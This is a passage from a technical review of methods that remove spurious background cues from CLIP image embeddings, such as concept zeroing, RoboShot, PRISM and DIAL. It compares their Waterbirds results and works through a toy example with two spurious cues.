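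The random deletions made the probe answer "landbird" more often, lowering accuracy on waterbirds to 0.22 and raising it on landbirds to 1.00, so the threshold moves easily in this experiment. The circuit edit shifted answers towards "waterbird". Without results for landbirds on water, which are also missing for SpLiCE, it is unclear whether the edit removed the background or only made the probe favour "waterbird".

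Selecting the concepts is automatic but requires background labels for the training images. It may also select the wrong concepts. Most training images with water show waterbirds, so a concept for gull plumage could appear only in the water circuit, and the edit would remove it along with the lake concept. Building the circuits from equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds on each background would avoid this.

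### Projecting out directions taken from text

RoboShot edits the finished embedding and finds the background without looking at any images. To get the directions, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, asked ChatGPT about the spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds. If the answer is "water background" and "land background", the difference between the two text embeddings, scaled to length 1, is a harmful direction $v$. A second question, about the true characteristics of the birds, gives helpful directions $u$, for example from "short beak" and "long beak". RoboShot removes the embedding's component along $v$ and doubles its component along $u$:

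$$x\leftarrow x-(x\cdot v)\,v,\qquad x\leftarrow x+(x\cdot u)\,u$$

The removal step is the same as setting a concept's coefficient to zero in an orthonormal dictionary while keeping the residual. When the removed direction $v$ is the concept vector $C_j$, both subtract $a_jC_j$. The two methods differ only in where the direction comes from.

Adila and colleagues illustrate the edit with two coordinates, one for water against land and one for landbird against waterbird. An image of a landbird on water has the embedding $(0.7, 0.3)$. The class text embeddings also contain some background: $(0.4,-0.6)$ for "waterbird" and $(-0.4,0.6)$ for "landbird". The image therefore scores 0.10 for "waterbird" and −0.10 for "landbird", and is misclassified. ChatGPT's answer gives an imperfect background direction, $(0.9,0.1)$. Removing it leaves about $(-0.02,0.22)$, which scores 0.14 for "landbird" and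 −0.14 for "waterbird". Then boosting the helpful direction, $(0.1,0.9)$, raises the "landbird" score to 0.26.

The harmful direction in this example mixes water with landbirds. CLIP seems more likely to associate water with *waterbirds*, which would give a direction such as $(0.9,-0.1)$. A hard-to-recognize waterbird on water, with the embedding $(0.7,-0.05)$, starts with a score of 0.31 for "waterbird". Removing the direction leaves about $(0.003,0.027)$, which the classifier labels as a landbird. Text directions can therefore be entangled in the same way as directions learned from images.

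Adila and colleagues also prove a bound on how much of the harmful concept remains. Suppose there are $k$ concepts, the image has a coefficient of $\alpha_s$ for harmful concept $s$, and the text direction for it has a coefficient of $\gamma_s$ on that concept plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ on each of the others. The expected coefficient after the edit, $\mathbb E[A_s]$, then satisfies

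$$\bigl|\mathbb E[A_s]\bigr|\le\left|\frac{(k-1)\,\alpha_s\sigma^2}{\gamma_s^2}\right|+\left|\sum_{t\ne s}\frac{\alpha_s\sigma^2}{\gamma_t^2}\right|$$

The sum covers the other harmful and helpful directions. With 50 concepts, four directions, $\alpha_s=0.7$, $\sigma=0.05$ and every $\gamma=0.9$, at most about 0.11 of the original 0.7 remains on average. The theorem assumes that the noise averages to zero, which rules out a systematic link between water and waterbirds.

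The experiments on Waterbirds separate the effect of removal from that of boosting:

| Model and measure | Original | Removal only | Boosting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, average | 80.7% | 82.0% | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| ViT-B/32, worst group | 27.9% | 50.4% | 30.2% | 54.4% |
| ViT-L/14, average | 88.7% | 82.7% | 88.3% | 79.9% |
| ViT-L/14, worst group | 27.3% | 35.8% | 29.8% | 45.2% |

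For ViT-B/32, removal alone accounts for 22.5 of the 26.5 points gained in the worst group. Another table in the paper gives the final average as 82.0%, but the 28.6-point gap listed beside it fits 83.0%. ViT-L/14 gained less in the worst group (17.9 points) and lost much more average accuracy (8.8 points).

RoboShot made one vision-language model, ALIGN, less accurate. Average accuracy dropped from 72.0% to 50.9%, and worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 41.0%. The gap between the two still shrank from 21.7 to 9.9 points because the average fell further.

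The result also depends on which language model is used to generate the directions. With ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy was 54.4% with directions from ChatGPT, 39.9% with GPT-2, 36.5% with LLaMA and 32.4% with Flan-T5. All four improved on the original 27.9%, but the best and worst differed by 22.0 points, almost as much as the largest gain of 26.5 points.

### Learned projections and sparse autoencoders

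Later methods replace RoboShot's fixed projection with a learned one or replace its text directions with a dictionary. *PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write descriptions of each class in different surroundings. It then learns a matrix that moves descriptions of the same class closer together and separates descriptions of different classes in the same surroundings. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, this raised average accuracy from 89.3% to 93.6% and worst-group accuracy from 36.4% to 84.2%. A simpler version, PRISM-mini, only projects out the text embeddings of the background attributes. It reached 92.6% average accuracy and 69.5% worst-group accuracy.

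PRISM-mini is similar to RoboShot's removal step, which achieved only 35.8% worst-group accuracy with the same type of model. Some of this difference comes from the two papers' different baselines. The rest may come from the lists of attributes, or from projecting out each attribute instead of the difference between two attributes. So the choice of which directions to remove can matter more than how they are removed.

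PRISM also needs a good language model. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 84.0% with descriptions from GPT-4o but only 58.9% with Llama 3.2, below the 72.8% of unedited CLIP. Training uses no images, but it does require choosing settings such as the margin by which the method separates the classes. Molahasani and colleagues found that a margin of 0.6 gave the highest worst-group accuracy on both datasets. Repeating that search on a new dataset would require images with group labels.

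DIAL is closer to zeroing learned concepts. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, encode the images with a sparse autoencoder and look for features associated with a named cue, such as "male". A feature scores highly if its direction resembles the cue's text embedding and its coefficient is higher in images that CLIP assigns to the cue. DIAL then removes part or all of the space spanned by these features:

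$$\hat x_{\text{clean}}=\hat x-\lambda\,QQ^\top\hat x$$

The columns of $Q$ are an orthonormal basis of that space, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the removal. Unlike setting overlapping coefficients to zero, this method stops related features that stay in the embedding from contributing along the deleted directions.

DIAL edits only the images that seem likely to be misclassified, for example because they lie far from the average of their predicted class. This could avoid the accuracy loss that other edits cause on matched birds. A variant, DIAL+, also finds the cue by looking for features whose removal often changes the prediction for these suspect images.

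On CelebA with ViT-B/32, DIAL raised average accuracy from 84.3% to 85.5% and worst-group accuracy from 78.9% to 83.5%. DIAL+ came within 0.3 points of both results without being given the cue. Yalavarthi and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 80.5% for RoboShot, the same figure as in the RoboShot paper. But the unedited classifier in that paper scored 72.7%, about six points lower than the one in theirs, so the comparison probably mixes results from different prompts.

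### The Waterbirds results side by side

Each cell in the last two columns gives the accuracy before and after the edit. Two methods have results for only two groups, so their last column gives the accuracy for waterbirds on land, which may not have been the worst group.

| Method | Model and classifier | What the edit requires | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, learned concepts | ViT-B/32, zero-shot | Images, background descriptions | 84.8% → 89.6% | 38.1% → 60.7% |
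| Bhalla and colleagues, words | ViT-B/32, probe | Class labels, list of words | not reported | 48% → 60% |
| *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, concept circuits | ViT-B/32, probe | Class and background labels | not reported | 48% → 71% |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues, ten components | ViT-B/16, zero-shot | Images, location words | 72.7% → 79.0% | 50.7% → 74.4% |
| Gentile and colleagues, singular values | ViT-L/14, zero-shot | Language model | 73.5% → 82.7% | 47.9% → 70.6% |
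| Adila and colleagues, RoboShot | ViT-B/32, zero-shot | Language model | 80.7% → 83.0% | 27.9% → 54.4% |
| Adila and colleagues, RoboShot | ViT-L/14, zero-shot | Language model | 88.7% → 79.9% | 27.3% → 45.2% |
| Molahasani and colleagues, PRISM-mini | ViT-L/14, zero-shot | Language model | 89.3% → 92.6% | 36.4% → 69.5% |
| Molahasani and colleagues, PRISM | ViT-L/14, zero-shot | Language model | 89.3% → 93.6% | 36.4% → 84.2% |

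We can't rank the methods by their final accuracies, because the unedited classifiers already differ so much. Zero-shot ViT-L/14 has a worst-group accuracy of 27.3%, 36.4% or 47.9% in these papers, and Wu and Cai measured 45.3%. That spread of about 20 points is nearly as large as most of the gains. It could come from the wording of the class texts or from the pretrained weights, since several teams have trained the ViT-L/14 architecture on different data.

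The test images differ too. Balasubramanian and colleagues used their regenerated dataset, which may be easier, and for their main results Adila and colleagues used all the images, including the training split.

The averages are even less comparable than the worst-group accuracies. Balasubramanian and colleagues weight the groups equally, but the weighting in PRISM is unclear. One of its tables lists zero-shot accuracies of 99.0%, 87.6%, 38.3% and 59.8% for the four groups and an overall accuracy of 92.8%. Weighting the groups by their shares of either the training or the test split does not produce that overall figure.

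Comparisons within a paper are safer. They support four conclusions:

- Zeroing chosen singular vectors works much better than zeroing random ones, and slightly better than zeroing whole heads.
- Most of RoboShot's gain with ViT-B/32 comes from removal.
- PRISM's learned matrix beats its simple projection by 14.7 points in the worst group.
- The circuit edit recognises more waterbirds on land than an edit based on a sparse autoencoder, if only the two land groups count.

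Even a single table can mix results from different papers. Molahasani and colleagues credit RoboShot with a gain of 8.8 points, from their own baseline of 36.4% to 45.2%. The RoboShot paper also reports 45.2%, but from a baseline of 27.3%, a gain of 17.9 points. If Molahasani and colleagues copied that figure, their table understates RoboShot's gain by about half.

Subtracting each paper's own baseline gives a rough comparison of the remaining methods. Zeroing learned concepts gained 22.6 points in the worst group, the singular-value edit 22.7, the ten components 23.7, and RoboShot 26.5 with the small model and 17.9 with the large one. These gains are similar enough that differences in setup could explain the order. PRISM's gain was much larger, at 47.8 points, and its result most needs independent replication.

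A fair comparison would test every method with the same pretrained weights, the same pair of class texts and the standard test split, and report accuracy for all four groups. This would take little compute, because most of these edits need only a few matrix multiplications once the 5,794 test embeddings exist.

### What a dictionary adds to direct projection

With a dictionary, the user can see what is in the images before deleting anything. RoboShot and PRISM use a language model to guess which cues a dataset might contain. This can identify predictable cues, such as water behind waterbirds, but not the red feeding trough that one camera trap happens to face. A dictionary learned from the photographs might contain a concept for the trough, and the user would see it when looking at the images with the highest coefficients for that concept.

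A dictionary can also help find cues that nobody suspected. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* gives two examples from a classifier trained on ImageNet, "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds. The method looks for concepts that strongly influence a class but rarely occur in its images. This works for cues that are rare in the comparison images, but it would miss a background that appears in nearly every example of the class.

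Zeroing also lets the user choose more precisely what to remove. The direction from "land background" to "water background" covers one contrast, whereas a dictionary can have separate concepts for bamboo, lakes and beaches. An ecologist could zero the bamboo concept and keep a reed concept that also responds to herons. With direct projection, she would have to write a text for each concept, and its embedding might not point in the right direction.

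Text directions, like dictionaries, can be inspected. One can sort the images by $x\cdot v$ for any text direction $v$ and look at both ends of the list. If one end has lakes with ducks and the other has forests with and without birds, the direction probably mixes water with waterbirds. This check takes one dot product per image and is worth doing before any projection.

The main drawback of a dictionary is that someone has to name the concepts, decide which ones are spurious and choose a cut-off. Gentile and colleagues show that a language model can do the sorting for 4,096 vectors, which would be tedious by hand. They state their cut-off, 3 out of 5, but do not report how many vectors it removed, and a different language model might rate the borderline cases differently.

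Zeroing also introduces reconstruction error when the user rebuilds the embedding from the remaining concepts. Direct projection avoids this error because it starts from the original embedding. Dictionary users can avoid it too by subtracting the unwanted concepts from the original embedding, which keeps the residual.

Zeroing and projection work on stored embeddings, so a company with a database of a billion image vectors could edit them without the original images. Editing the encoder requires access to the model's weights or internal activations, and every image has to pass through the network again.

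### When an image has more than one cue

Waterbirds has one cue by design, so it cannot show what happens to the others when an edit removes the background. They can become more important even if the edit leaves them untouched. Suppose that a classifier distinguishes city cars from country cars. Let $y$ be the true class, $b$ the background and $o$ an object beside the car, each with a value of +1 for the city and −1 for the country. The margin is

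$$0.3y+0.4b+0.35o$$

and deleting the background leaves $0.3y+0.35o$. The table shows the margins for a city car, where a positive number is a correct answer.

| Background | Object | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | City | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| City | Country | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Country | City | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Country | Country | −0.45 | −0.05 |

Before the edit, a city background could outweigh a misleading object. Afterwards, the prediction depends only on the object. If all four combinations of background and object are equally common, the accuracy difference between city and country backgrounds falls from 50 points to zero, while the difference between city and country objects rises from 50 points to 100. Average accuracy falls from 75% to 50%, even though the edit removes the background perfectly.

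The object's weight did not change in this example because the class texts of a zero-shot classifier are fixed. A classifier retrained after the edit could rely on the object even more. If the object matches the car in 95% of the training images, the classifier can easily use it in place of the missing background, much as "water" and "bamboo" replaced deleted concepts in Enouen and Galhotra's bottleneck.

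UrbanCars is a benchmark of composite photographs with two spurious cues. The task is to tell urban cars from country cars, and both the scene and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, usually match the type of car. The two classes and two cues give eight groups. Measuring a separate accuracy difference for each cue shows whether an edit that reduces reliance on one cue has increased reliance on the other.

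In the invented case, deleting both cues leaves a margin of $0.3y$ and solves the problem. Real cues are harder to separate, and each further deletion can remove more of the object that defines the class. Holstege and colleagues saw this kind of loss when they removed sex and glasses together. A user with a dictionary could delete the cues one at a time, measure performance on all the groups after each step, and stop when a deletion hurts performance more than it helps.
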